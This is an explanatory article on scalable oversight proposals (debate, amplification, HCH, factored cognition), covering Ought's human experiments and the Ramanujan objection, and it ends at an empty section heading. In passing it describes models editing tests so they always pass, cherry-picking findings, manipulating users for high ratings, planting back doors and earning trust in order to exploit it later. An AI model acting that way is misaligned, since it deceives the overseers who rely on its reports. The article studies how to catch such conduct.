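# Debate, amplification and factored cognition: whether superhuman reasoning can be broken into claims a human can judge

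## What debate, amplification and factored cognition ask of a human judge

Debate, amplification and factored cognition are related proposals for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot check unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and training rewards each for winning. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions for copies of a model, and the model then learns to imitate the combined answer. Factored cognition, the idea behind both, is doing a hard piece of thinking as many small, mostly independent pieces. Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate and amplification in two 2018 papers, and the research organisation Ought was working on factored cognition by that year.

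All three proposals assume that anything a capable model knows can be supported by an argument whose individual steps a person can judge. If this is true, people can train systems that know far more than they do, but where the assumption fails, training may reward wrong answers that sound right.

### The missing reward signal

Training a model requires a way to score its outputs. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where that score comes from. A program can compute it for a game of Go, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs. For tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, no single person can do the work or take in enough of it to judge someone else's. Waiting to see how the economy grows would eventually give a score, but far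 too slowly to learn from. Developers therefore tend to use a proxy, which can go wrong when a model optimises it strongly. For example, a model trained on user-reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

The difficulty remains with models built since 2018. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, credit much of recent AI progress to tasks that come with automatic checks, such as numerical answers, machine-checkable proofs and test suites for code. Their example of a task without such a check is an AI agent carrying out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent could compute statistics for hundreds of subpopulations, pick the most surprising and write it up as if it had been the original question. Even an expert would struggle to catch this from the finished output. Li and colleagues add that models in slightly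 misconfigured coding environments often edit the tests so that they always pass, and that some of these models later acted dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

### One debate, step by step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, start from a ladder of difficulty. On the lowest rung a person can show the model what to do. Higher up, the person cannot do the task but recognises a good result, as with a robot's backflip. Higher still, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so another system has to point it out. The alleged flaw may itself be a mistake, and then someone has to point that out too. A debate lets two systems carry on this regress until the judge has enough to decide. It runs as follows:

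1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true things.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to raise its chance of winning.

The two debaters can be copies of one model. After training, a user can take the answer from step 2 without running the debate.

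Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side believes that nothing it could add would change the judge's mind. Neither debater discusses Bali's beaches or Alaska in summer, and one who drops the disputed point to propose Hawaii loses. Unlike in ordinary competitive debating, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's arguments to win, so the exchange can stay short.

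All this helps only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it. They treat this as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting.

### A small argument tree

An argument tree has a claim at its root. Subclaims jointly support that claim, further subclaims support each of those, and so on down to leaves that a person can judge directly. Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea by counting primes. In a version small enough to do by hand, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to back her total with a count for each half of the range. Bob says which half is wrong, and she has to split that half again.

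```
0–15: 7 primes                  false (6)
├── 0–7: 4 primes               true
└── 8–15: 3 primes              false (2)
    ├── 8–11: 1 prime           true
    └── 12–15: 2 primes         false (1)
        ├── 12–13: 1 prime      true
        └── 14–15: 1 prime      false (0)
            ├── 14: not prime   true
            └── 15: prime       false (3 × 5)
```

At each split the judge checks a single sum. Alice's sums are all correct, such as 4 + 3 = 7 and 1 + 2 = 3, so checking them never exposes her error. But if the total is wrong, one of the halves must be wrong too, and following the wrong half through four splits leads to the false claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks only one of the sixteen leaves in the fully expanded tree. For all the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, the full tree would have more than 10³⁰ leaves, while the debate would take a hundred splits and one test for primality.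 If Alice had said six and given correct counts at every split, Bob would have had no winning reply. Her tree would then have been a checkable decomposition, meaning a tree in which a person can correctly judge every leaf and every step from subclaims to claim.

### Why the 2018 paper compares debate with PSPACE

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, and Irving and colleagues use it to estimate how much debate could widen the range of questions a judge can answer. They replace the human with a polynomial-time algorithm H, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can answer the questions in the class P. If someone else supplies a solution for H to check, H can settle the questions in NP, much as a person can check a completed sudoku more easily than solve one.

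If Alice makes a statement x and Bob gives a reply y, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning questions of whether Alice can say something about q to which Bob has no good answer. Each further statement adds a quantifier. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. This follows directly from a standard theorem that any PSPACE problem can be written as an alternating chain ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ …, because the debaters take turns filling in the variables.

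Some computations in PSPACE take exponentially many steps. Suppose one debater, Alice, states how a simulated physical system ends up after that many steps, and what state it was in halfway. The other debater, Bob, says which half is wrong, and they keep halving until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can compute. An honest debater has to follow only the disputed half each time, so a short transcript can settle a question whose full justification nobody could read. Go is a looser example. The best opening move depends on the whole tree of possible games, but an amateur who watches two strong players finish one game learns something about which moves were good.

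The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation and that the judge never errs. The prime-counting tree shows how much the unlimited computation matters, since Bob has to know which half holds the false count. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes among n-bit numbers takes on the order of 2ⁿᐟ² steps, which is about 10¹⁵ for 100-bit numbers and infeasible for 1,000-bit ones. If Bob could only guess, he would choose correctly at all four splits of the small tree one time in sixteen, and at all hundred splits of the large tree practically never. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and do not expect trainable systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

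### The digit experiment

The one formal experiment in *AI safety via debate* dates from a time when language models could not hold a conversation, and it used no language. Its game uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters see a digit that the judge cannot see. One argues for the right label and the other for a wrong one, and they take turns revealing single pixels until the judge has seen four or six. The judge is a small neural network trained beforehand to guess digits from that many randomly chosen pixels. The debaters had no training, and a search program with full access to the judge chose their pixels.

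| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater's win rate, liar free to change label | Honest debater's win rate, liar committed to one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Much of the gain comes from making the liar commit in advance. Most of the lies that still worked were that a digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because debaters could show only nonzero pixels, so an honest debater could not win by pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

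These debaters had more information than the judge but did not reason better. Irving and colleagues used the information advantage as a stand-in for superior intelligence. The judge could also rely on every pixel being accurate and already had the ten categories in dispute. The results support the fairly narrow claim that evidence picked by two opponents can help a weak judge more than evidence picked at random.

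### One round of amplification

Amplification builds the training signal out of the model itself. Christiano and colleagues write H for a human expert, X for the model and Amplify^H(X) for the expert working with several copies of the model. One round goes like this:

1. H receives a question Q and asks a subquestion that would help with it.
2. X answers, and H goes on asking, up to a fixed number of subquestions.
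3. H combines the answers into an answer A to the original question.
4. X trains on the pair (Q, A), so that it learns to give in one go the answer that H reached with help.

Human time is scarce, so another model learns from the transcripts to ask subquestions and combine the answers as the human H does. It then produces the question-answer pairs used to train the model X.

At the start, X answers at random and doesn't help H. X first learns the simple answers that H can give alone. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers in turn, so it is always learning from answers slightly better than its own. To compare two designs for a public transit system, H might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. H can split the question of usefulness further by asking about the riders each design serves, its capacity and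 its likely delays. Combining the answers takes value judgements, for instance about how much money a shorter wait is worth, and X is meant to learn those along with the skill. The split need not be efficient, because H can still teach X something even if ten copies of X working together do only 10% better than one.

The 2018 experiments tested this training loop on five puzzles. One was to find where an item ends up after up to 64 applications of the same shuffle, and another was to find the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program stood in for H, so the decompositions were built in. To apply a shuffle 2k times, the program first found where the item goes after k rounds and then where that result goes after another k. X learned all five tasks at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. The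 program handled between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

### HCH and factored cognition

Repeating the round deepens the tree. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate experiments with Christiano, described the process on the podcast AXRP (2021). A first model imitates a person doing small tasks. The next imitates that person directing the first model, which makes a tree of depth two. Eventually one model imitates a large tree.

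The ideal limit is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a man named Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so he can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. Christiano first published the definition in 2016, as the best way he had of specifying a person's "enlightened judgment". The recursion helps only if each Hugh answers what he can and breaks the rest into smaller questions, because no question gets answered if every Hugh passes his on unchanged.

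A commenter asked what such a tree could do with ten levels if each person had a day to think and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that it might get from no calculus to general relativity, but added that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. The commenter was unconvinced, because one day is not enough for anyone to become fluent even in calculus. The two disagree over whether any amount of labour in one-day pieces can replace understanding that takes one person months to build up.

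Ought's *Factored Cognition* approaches the same question with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to work on a problem. They can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each but reply instantly. Each copy gets 100 assistants too, and so on. Ought wanted to know which tasks, if any, could not be solved this way, with each contributor handling a small piece without knowing the big picture.

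### Finding the decomposition and checking it

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, distinguished two versions of the factored cognition hypothesis in a comment on the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. In the strong version, a person can either answer any question correctly or split it into subquestions and combine the subanswers into the right answer. In the weak version, every correct answer has a tree of decompositions in which a person can verify each leaf, and each higher node given the answers below it. The person in this version also never approves a wrong answer based on correct subanswers. The weak version does not specify who comes up with the tree.

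In mathematics, finding an argument is often much harder than checking it. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by multiplying the primes on any finite list together and adding one, which gives a number that no prime on the list divides. Most people can follow this proof, but few would have thought to consider that number.

Amplification and HCH need the strong hypothesis, because a person has to do the decomposition. Debate needs only the weak one, provided the debaters are powerful enough to find the tree, so it requires less of the human and more of the AI. The distinction between the hypotheses is not perfectly sharp, since, as Shah pointed out, someone who accepts the weak one might get the strong one by searching through possible decompositions, depending on how much computation they allow. *AI safety via debate* also proposes bringing amplification closer to debate by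 training the part of the system that asks the subquestions as an opponent of the part that answers them.

Neither version has been established for the kinds of work people most want to supervise. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still treats which tasks can be usefully decomposed as an open question.

### Four requirements

For debate to reach the right verdict on a question, four things have to hold:

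1. The debaters can state their claims in concepts that the judge has or can learn.
2. A checkable decomposition exists.
3. An honest debater with realistic computing power can find the flaw in a false argument.
4. The judge can tell an argument whose flaws would have come to light from one whose flaws would have stayed hidden.

A judge can sometimes decide a debate without understanding the concepts in it. *AI safety via debate* gives the example of a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debate narrows to four statements: the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and therefore the free functor is unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the last statement follows if both debaters accept the first three. Irving and colleagues expected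 the example to leave readers uneasy. It works only because the terms obey formal rules. People also reason constantly with concepts that nobody has formalised, and a debater who used one would have to teach it to the judge or persuade the judge to trust it.

Even when the judge understands every word, an argument may not break down into a tree of claims the judge can check. Experts often know things from long experience. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, suspect that experts are justified in 90% confidence far more often than they could, in reasonable time, write out an argument for that confidence in which a layperson could check every step. Evidence from many weak sources is also a problem. One debater can summarise it and the other can attack any item in the summary, which works when the items combine by simple addition but may not work otherwise. Judges also make mistakes. Much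 of the theory of debate treats human judgment as an oracle, a device that answers yes or no to any question and is correct by definition. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly.

The PSPACE theorem assumes that a debater can find the flaws in an opponent's argument. In debates between people, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which few of the argument's many steps are wrong. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which sounds weak. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem and thought it might limit amplification as well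 as debate.

The roles can also be reversed. An honest debater presents a long argument for a true conclusion, and a dishonest opponent insists that it contains a mistake but cannot say where. The two situations look almost alike to the judge, because any step the judge checks in the honest argument holds up, and a step checked in the obfuscated one almost always does too. An opponent's failure to find a flaw counts in an argument's favour only if the opponent would have found one if there were one. The honest debater may well know from seeing many similar arguments that the opponent would have, but still have no way to show the judge.

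## Programming by relay: people splitting problems, 2018 to 2020

Between 2018 and 2020, Ought had groups of people try factored cognition on problems that one person could usually solve in a few minutes to an hour or two.

### Ten minutes a player

From September to November 2018, volunteer programmers worked in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that need both some insight and a working program. One of the easier puzzles asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player got the puzzle, a shared document for notes and an editor for code. Every ten minutes a new player took over, with only the notes and the code to go on. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website confirms automatically.

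The puzzle about sums shows what a good handover might look like. Let p(n, m) be the number of ways to write n using no number larger than m. Each way either leaves m out or uses it at least once, so p(n, m) = p(n, m − 1) + p(n − m, m). Spotting this rule is most of the difficulty. A player who spotted it could put it in the notes, and the next could turn it into code without learning what the puzzle was. The answer is p(100, 99), or 190,569,291.

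Ought (2018) counted 98 sign-ups and 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, totaling about 47 hours of work. A later tally gave 103 players and 48 hours. The players solved four puzzles.

The organisers estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, and concluded that the relay was probably less efficient, though they had no group of solo players to compare it with. Puzzles got only seven attempts on average, or 70 minutes of work, and 15 of the 40 got fewer than five. Many chains therefore stopped at a point when a lone programmer might not have finished either. Some players could not have solved the puzzles alone, so Ought found it hard to tell which failures came from splitting the work.

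The individual chains are more informative than the totals. One chain solved a puzzle called Prize Strings in three attempts. Another made thirteen attempts at A Scoop of Blancmange and reached an answer that was off by only 0.00000001. The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on Pandigital Step Numbers. They made real progress, but the code that tracked which digits a number had used contained one wrong line, which no player found in their ten minutes. No one had planted the bug, but like the flaw in an obfuscated argument, it was hard to find because almost any line a player checked would have been correct.

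One player later recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that could be done without understanding the full puzzle. Ought also noticed that chains seemed to go better when players spent part of their turn tidying up for the next person, wrote tests for finished pieces and kept a list of tasks. People usually needed several attempts to learn to do this, because their instinct was to push the puzzle as far forward as possible before time ran out.

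### Reading questions, ninety seconds at a time

Ought ran a second set of experiments that autumn with Mosaic, a web app that arranges questions in a tree. Seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations met online for seven one-hour sessions. In all but one session they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Each participant saw one question at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or split it into subquestions for others.

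Groups working this way took at least one to two hours on a question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes, and they finished only a few in the time they had. Ought found that short time limits made people frantic, and thought it better to limit how much text each person could read and write, to perhaps 400 characters. It also suggested saving effort by having a participant with full background information and no time limit directly answer the subquestions that everyone agreed were easy to split, leaving the doubtful ones for the group. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition looked "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the participants could learn to answer SAT questions reliably with more time, but suspected that the sessions had not yet reached the hard part of the problem.

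### From splitting the work to splitting the check

The relay and the Mosaic sessions tested the strong version of factored cognition, in which people have to find the decomposition themselves. They are much weaker evidence about whether a checkable decomposition exists. Every Project Euler puzzle has a known answer that some readable program computes, so the 36 unsolved puzzles almost certainly had solutions that a person could have checked step by step, but the players did not find them. That failure is a bigger problem for amplification than for debate, where the AI supplies the decomposition.

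Ought moved in the same direction in March 2019, when it stopped asking people to produce answers in pieces and began asking them to judge finished answers in pieces. For example, instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, a participant would decide which of two proposed lists, "dog" or "cat", was better. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains the switch. If an expert or a machine can already give good answers, people don't need to reproduce that ability in small steps. Checking is also often easier than solving, and a verdict on which of two answers is better can serve directly as a training signal, whereas training on a demonstration also requires a measure of how far the model's behaviour is from it.

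In Ought's experiments, splitting any interesting task required enormous trees of work. To keep the trees manageable, Ought considered letting experts answer whole branches directly while adversaries picked the branches most likely to fail. This design was already close to debate.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide, for example, what a Pitchfork music reviewer thought of an album, while reading at most 650 characters, too few to cover the review. Two experts who had read the whole review gave rival answers. One was honest, and the other tried to convince the judge of a plausible wrong answer. Neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Each question started the same contest again with a different judge, until some judge chose an answer without asking anything further.

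By October 2019 Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. It had hoped that good questioning strategies would emerge as participants tried to win, but many of the strategies they devised worked only in this game, and even the staff struggled to find good ones. The trees were also still too big. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for more than two months without reaching a verdict on the original question. Ought responded by having the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and yield to each other on the rest. The prime-counting debate uses the same shortcut.

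### Forty-nine claims about film reviews

In Ought's next experiment, experts built the whole argument in advance and other people checked it one step at a time. This design removed the search for a strategy. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes the results.

An expert read a film review, picked at random from a set that Ought credited to Roger Ebert, and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built a tree of subclaims under it, each supported by short quotations from the review. A second expert chose other quotations to undermine each step. At least four people judged each step. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely the step's top claim was to be true, given the evidence beneath it. The method accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed.

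In this simplified example, the claim at the top is false:

```
The reviewer is glad that the film's political message
spread around the world although China had banned the film
├── The review stresses the film's reading of Chinese history
├── The review stresses its criticism of Chinese communism
├── The review describes a politically charged reception
└── The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading anyway
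```

The judges accepted it. But the reviewer was pleased by the spread of the film's artistic treatment of history, and nothing in the tree shows pleasure at the political message in particular. The second expert could reply only with quotations from the review, and so had no way to point out that this evidence was missing.

Ought analysed 49 trees and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim were right about 20 of 51 claims, no better than chance. The table compares them with judges who also saw quotations supporting the claim directly (depth 1), and with judges of trees that had a layer of subclaims between the claim and the quotations (depth 2).

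| What the judges worked from | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Share of all claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| Depth 1 | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Depth 2 | 91% | 42% | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method worked, because Ought saw the data before choosing how to combine the judges' estimates for a step and how high the combined estimate had to be for the step to pass. It chose these settings separately for each row, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping false ones rare. The best setting for depth 2 was close to letting the most sceptical judge decide and failing a step only if that judge's estimate was below 23%. With a more ordinary rule, the 25th percentile of the estimates and a pass mark of 50%, fewer than 60% of the verdicts were right, compared with 51% for always answering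 "false".

The settings mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and gave most steps an average above 50% even when the claim was false.

Under the more ordinary rule, nine false claims passed. Judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them, and the individual steps were too complicated in eight. Some quotations were also misleading out of context. In one tree, the claim that a film was about high-school activists rested on Ebert's phrases "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The rest of the review makes clear that the characters are immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the clues are scattered and hard to fit into a 200-character quotation.

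Twelve true claims failed under the same rule. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of those failures. In six, the evidence was too indirect for a small tree. For example, a paragraph in one review describes a kind woman's run of bad encounters, including one with a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of the novel she is reading. The whole paragraph shows that Ebert likes the film, but no single sentence does.

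Longer arguments would make the weakest-link rule harder to satisfy. Suppose judges wrongly reject one sound step in ten, independently of one another. A true claim resting on four steps then fails about a third of the time, and one resting on forty steps fails more than 98% of the time. Ought expected larger trees to help because they would allow simpler steps and leave room for indirect evidence. It hoped to show that depth-5 trees did better than depth-2 trees, which would require simpler steps to cut the error rate faster than the number of steps grew. With its 2020 data, Ought could not show a difference even between depths 1 and 2.

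Ought concluded that step-by-step checking can tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that in this form it was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. It also warned against generalising, because its own employees wrote both the claims and the trees, with instructions to choose claims that suited a tree of depth 2, and because some participants judged several steps of the same tree. The next items on Ought's list of factored-cognition projects are a tutorial and a software library, both from September 2022, for writing programs that combine many calls to a language model.

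### Do companies already show that people can't split problems?

In August 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the relay's failure should not have surprised anyone who had worked in a company. He said the piece was deliberately one-sided and harsher than his considered view. Companies are full of decent people who want to help, yet they still split cognitive work badly. A business owner knows what a contract is for and a lawyer knows contract law, but Wentworth expected that one person who knew both would usually come up with a much better contract than the two working together. People have had strong financial reasons to close this gap for centuries but haven't found a general way to do it.

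Wentworth accepted that some work divides very well, as on production lines and in competitive markets, but he objected to relying on division for everything. A plan to align AI by splitting the problem also has to split the subproblems, and then their subproblems. If people cannot split one of them without losing a crucial consideration, that can spoil the result. If a plan contains a hundred subproblems, and people can split each with 99% probability, independently of the others, the chance that they can split them all is about 37%. This assumes there is no way around a subproblem that people cannot split.

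An engineer who replied to him described why this happens in hardware design. A team of ten can build a better device than any one of its members, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and develop largely overlapping knowledge. The best way to solve a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, and someone has to know enough about both to see that. The engineer's view was that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail.

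Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI alignment, thought the comparison with companies left out two large differences. Economists' standard explanations of why organisations waste effort depend on their members having different interests, whereas copies of one person would want the same things. Human labour is also expensive, but an idealised tree like HCH can add as many coordinators as it needs.

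Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about twenty people where almost nobody played politics, but which still had plenty of coordination problems. He thought the problem was often a lack of information. Another commenter gave an example from a shared house early in the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely, but spent hours every week negotiating rules about risk until they charged themselves a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. With a price, they no longer had to work out what an evening with friends was worth to someone else. Dai replied that such work need not be a big problem if labour is free. Dai was also sceptical of HCH, but thought Wentworth had not shown why shared goals and unlimited labour would still fall short.

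Wentworth also thought that an enormous tree might select for the wrong answers. Suppose someone far down ignores the question and sends up a gripping but false message. Each person above has to choose which messages to pass on, so the top will receive the messages people are most inclined to pass on, even if everyone means well. We can't judge from Ought's experiments how serious this would be, because no one in the relay had to choose among thousands of competing answers.

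Rohin Shah argued that training a thousand employees in an elaborate way of collaborating costs about a thousand times as much as training one, while developers who reuse a single model have to work out the method only once. Wentworth agreed and said that if this was what would make HCH outperform existing institutions, researchers should test it on people soon. Shah also thought that relay players who agreed on a method in advance might have done much better, though he was not sure. Before anyone played, he predicted that one of the harder puzzles would take more than 250 hours of relay work, if a relay solved it at all. He would have been much more optimistic if each player had 30 minutes.

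Others pointed out that companies do grow, and that nearly all successful ones have many employees. Wentworth replied that a hundred people will get more done in a month than one person because they work a hundred times as many hours. Factored cognition depends on whether they can still do so when each of them does only a small, simple task. Company size cannot settle that, because employees spend years learning how their work fits with everyone else's.

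The relay was also inconclusive. Ben Goldhaber, who ran it, later said it had not been particularly informative, because he couldn't tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software were to blame for the failures. The players were mostly strangers with little practice and no special tools, and a few of them did much of the work. Their failures are reasonable evidence that untrained people split unfamiliar problems badly, but weak evidence about what a well-rehearsed group could do, and even weaker evidence about copies of a single model.

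Debate avoids some of these difficulties. An AI debater can keep the whole problem in view while it breaks an argument into steps, so nobody has to pick up a stranger's half-finished work. But a judge and a debater are in much the same position as the owner and the lawyer, since one knows what is wanted and the other knows the field. If the lawyer cannot explain to the owner what matters in a contract, a debater may have the same trouble with a judge, however well it organises the argument.

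When a commenter asked Wentworth whether a person could judge an arbitrarily complex mathematical argument by listening to superintelligent systems debate it, he said he would be far more optimistic about mathematics than about anything involving the real world. The relay puzzles were also mathematical, but the players had to find the solution, not just check one.

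## Ramanujan's continued fraction: answers reached by intuition

Most of the relay players could not find solutions they could easily have checked. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920) produced thousands of results that others could check but would not have thought of, and he could not always explain how he found them. AI alignment researchers have therefore treated him as a hard case for factored cognition.

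### The house-number puzzle

The houses on a street are numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. What are n and x?

P. C. Mahalanobis, a Cambridge friend of Ramanujan's, is said to have witnessed his reply, a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. Ramanujan explained that he had recognised immediately that the solution would be a continued fraction, then asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

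The answer is x = 204 and n = 288, and anyone can check it by addition. The 203 house numbers on the left average 102 and the 84 on the right average 246.5, so each side adds up to 20,706.

Finding the answer takes some algebra. The numbers 1 to x − 1 add up to x(x − 1)/2. The numbers from x + 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. If the two sides are equal, then

```
x² = n(n + 1)/2
8x² + 1 = 4n² + 4n + 1 = (2n + 1)²
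(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1
```

Substituting m = 2n + 1 and y = 2x turns the last line into m² − 2y² = 1, an example of Pell's equation. Dividing by y² gives (m/y)² = 2 + 1/y², so m/y must be very slightly larger than √2. Cutting off the continued fraction √2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)) after each term gives fractions close to √2: 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, gives a solution, with m on top and y below, and the equation has no other solutions in positive whole numbers.

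| m/y | Houses on the street (n) | House in question (x) |
|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 17/12 | 8 | 6 |
| 99/70 | 49 | 35 |
| 577/408 | 288 | 204 |
| 3363/2378 | 1,681 | 1,189 |

Only the street with 288 houses is in the right range.

A number theorist who knows Pell's equation well might see this reduction within a minute, and would then think of continued fractions immediately. Ramanujan had worked with continued fractions for years. Bruce Berndt, who proved the results in Ramanujan's early notebooks, was convinced that Ramanujan had worked out every step. The story is therefore only weak evidence that some thinking has no steps, but it illustrates how an expert can go through the steps too quickly to report them.

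### Checking an answer, checking a reason, reproducing the insight

Adding up the house numbers on each side of house 204 proves that it works for a street of 288 houses, but not that this is the only solution. To check that, a person could try all 451 possible values of n, or follow the algebra and either prove or trust the theorem that the continued fraction misses no solutions. Reproducing the insight is harder still, because it means looking at a row of houses and thinking of √2.

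In debate, a debater can supply the insight, but the people in amplification and HCH have to reach the answer themselves. They could solve the house puzzle by having 451 copies each test one street length. But most of Ramanujan's results were identities and equations, which often cover infinitely many cases, so copies could not try them all.

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) counts nearly 3,900 results by Ramanujan and notes that later mathematicians have proved almost all of them. Before those proofs existed, a colleague could judge whether a formula was true by testing it on particular numbers and considering how often Ramanujan had been right. G. H. Hardy, the Cambridge mathematician who received Ramanujan's first letters, said a single look showed that only a mathematician of the highest class could have written them. Hardy's judgment was reasonable, but he could hardly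 have broken it into steps for a layperson.

### The 2019 objection

Suppose an AI system proves theorems by reasoning as Ramanujan did. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* accepts that people could verify its results with explicit, step-by-step reasoning, as mathematicians have done for most of Ramanujan's, but questions whether such reasoning could replicate the intuitions that produced the results. No mathematician since Ramanujan seems to have thought in his style, and according to the post, there is no reason to expect that a tree of people writing subquestions to one another would do so.

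The post addresses "ascription universality", a property that Paul Christiano wanted HCH to have. It assumes that HCH would need to replicate the intuitions to have this property, but says this assumption may be wrong.

### What ascription universality requires

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* asks whether a large enough team of people can understand everything that a computer program of limited size could be said to know. If a program knew something relevant that its overseers could not find out, it might use that knowledge against them. For example, it might propose a computer design with a hidden back door. A universal overseer would know about any such back door that would work.

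The definition compares an overseer A, which answers questions, with an arbitrary program C. One can find out what A believes by asking it. Most programs do not answer questions, so people have to ascribe beliefs to them from their behavior. If a chess program plays well, an observer can assume it is trying to win and work out which positions it rates highly. If a program outputs 1 for a prime number and would have output 0 otherwise, an observer can say that it "knows" the number is prime. The definition counts every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs, both to the whole program and to any part of it.

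A then has to be better informed than C in the eyes of an observer. Write 𝔼 for the observer's expectations, 𝔼ᴬ for A's and 𝔼ᶜ for those ascribed to C. A "epistemically dominates" C if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

```
𝔼[ X | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ) ] = 𝔼[ 𝔼ᴬ[X] | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ) ]
```

Suppose the observer learns that A gives a formula a 30% chance of being true and C gives it 95%. If A dominates C, the observer's estimate will be 30%, because the observer thinks A has already taken into account anything useful in C's estimate. A can dominate C without being right every time.

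No single overseer can dominate every program, so Christiano lets the overseer grow with the program. A method of oversight is ascription universal if, for every program, it yields an overseer that dominates the program and is only slightly more powerful. For HCH, he hoped that, for some constant k, a version with budget kN would dominate one with budget N.

The requirement is demanding because programs can be reliable for reasons nobody understands. Suppose a search through millions of small programs keeps the one that best predicted which conjectures mathematicians went on to prove. Its record would be a good reason to trust its next prediction. If HCH ignored the program because it could not follow the program's reasoning, the observer would trust the program more than HCH, and HCH would fail the test.

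HCH could also ask, as one of its subquestions, how often the program has been right, and then adopt the program's predictions without sharing its intuition. But this covers only predictions that people can score. A program might also answer truthfully for a while to earn trust and exploit it later, in which case HCH would need to know what was going on inside the program as well.

The definition compares beliefs and places no requirement on how A arrives at them. HCH could therefore be universal without reproducing Ramanujan's insight, provided it learned what he knew in some other way. This answers the objection as the 2019 post stated it, but leaves open how much computation the other way would take.

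### The cost of reverse engineering the prover

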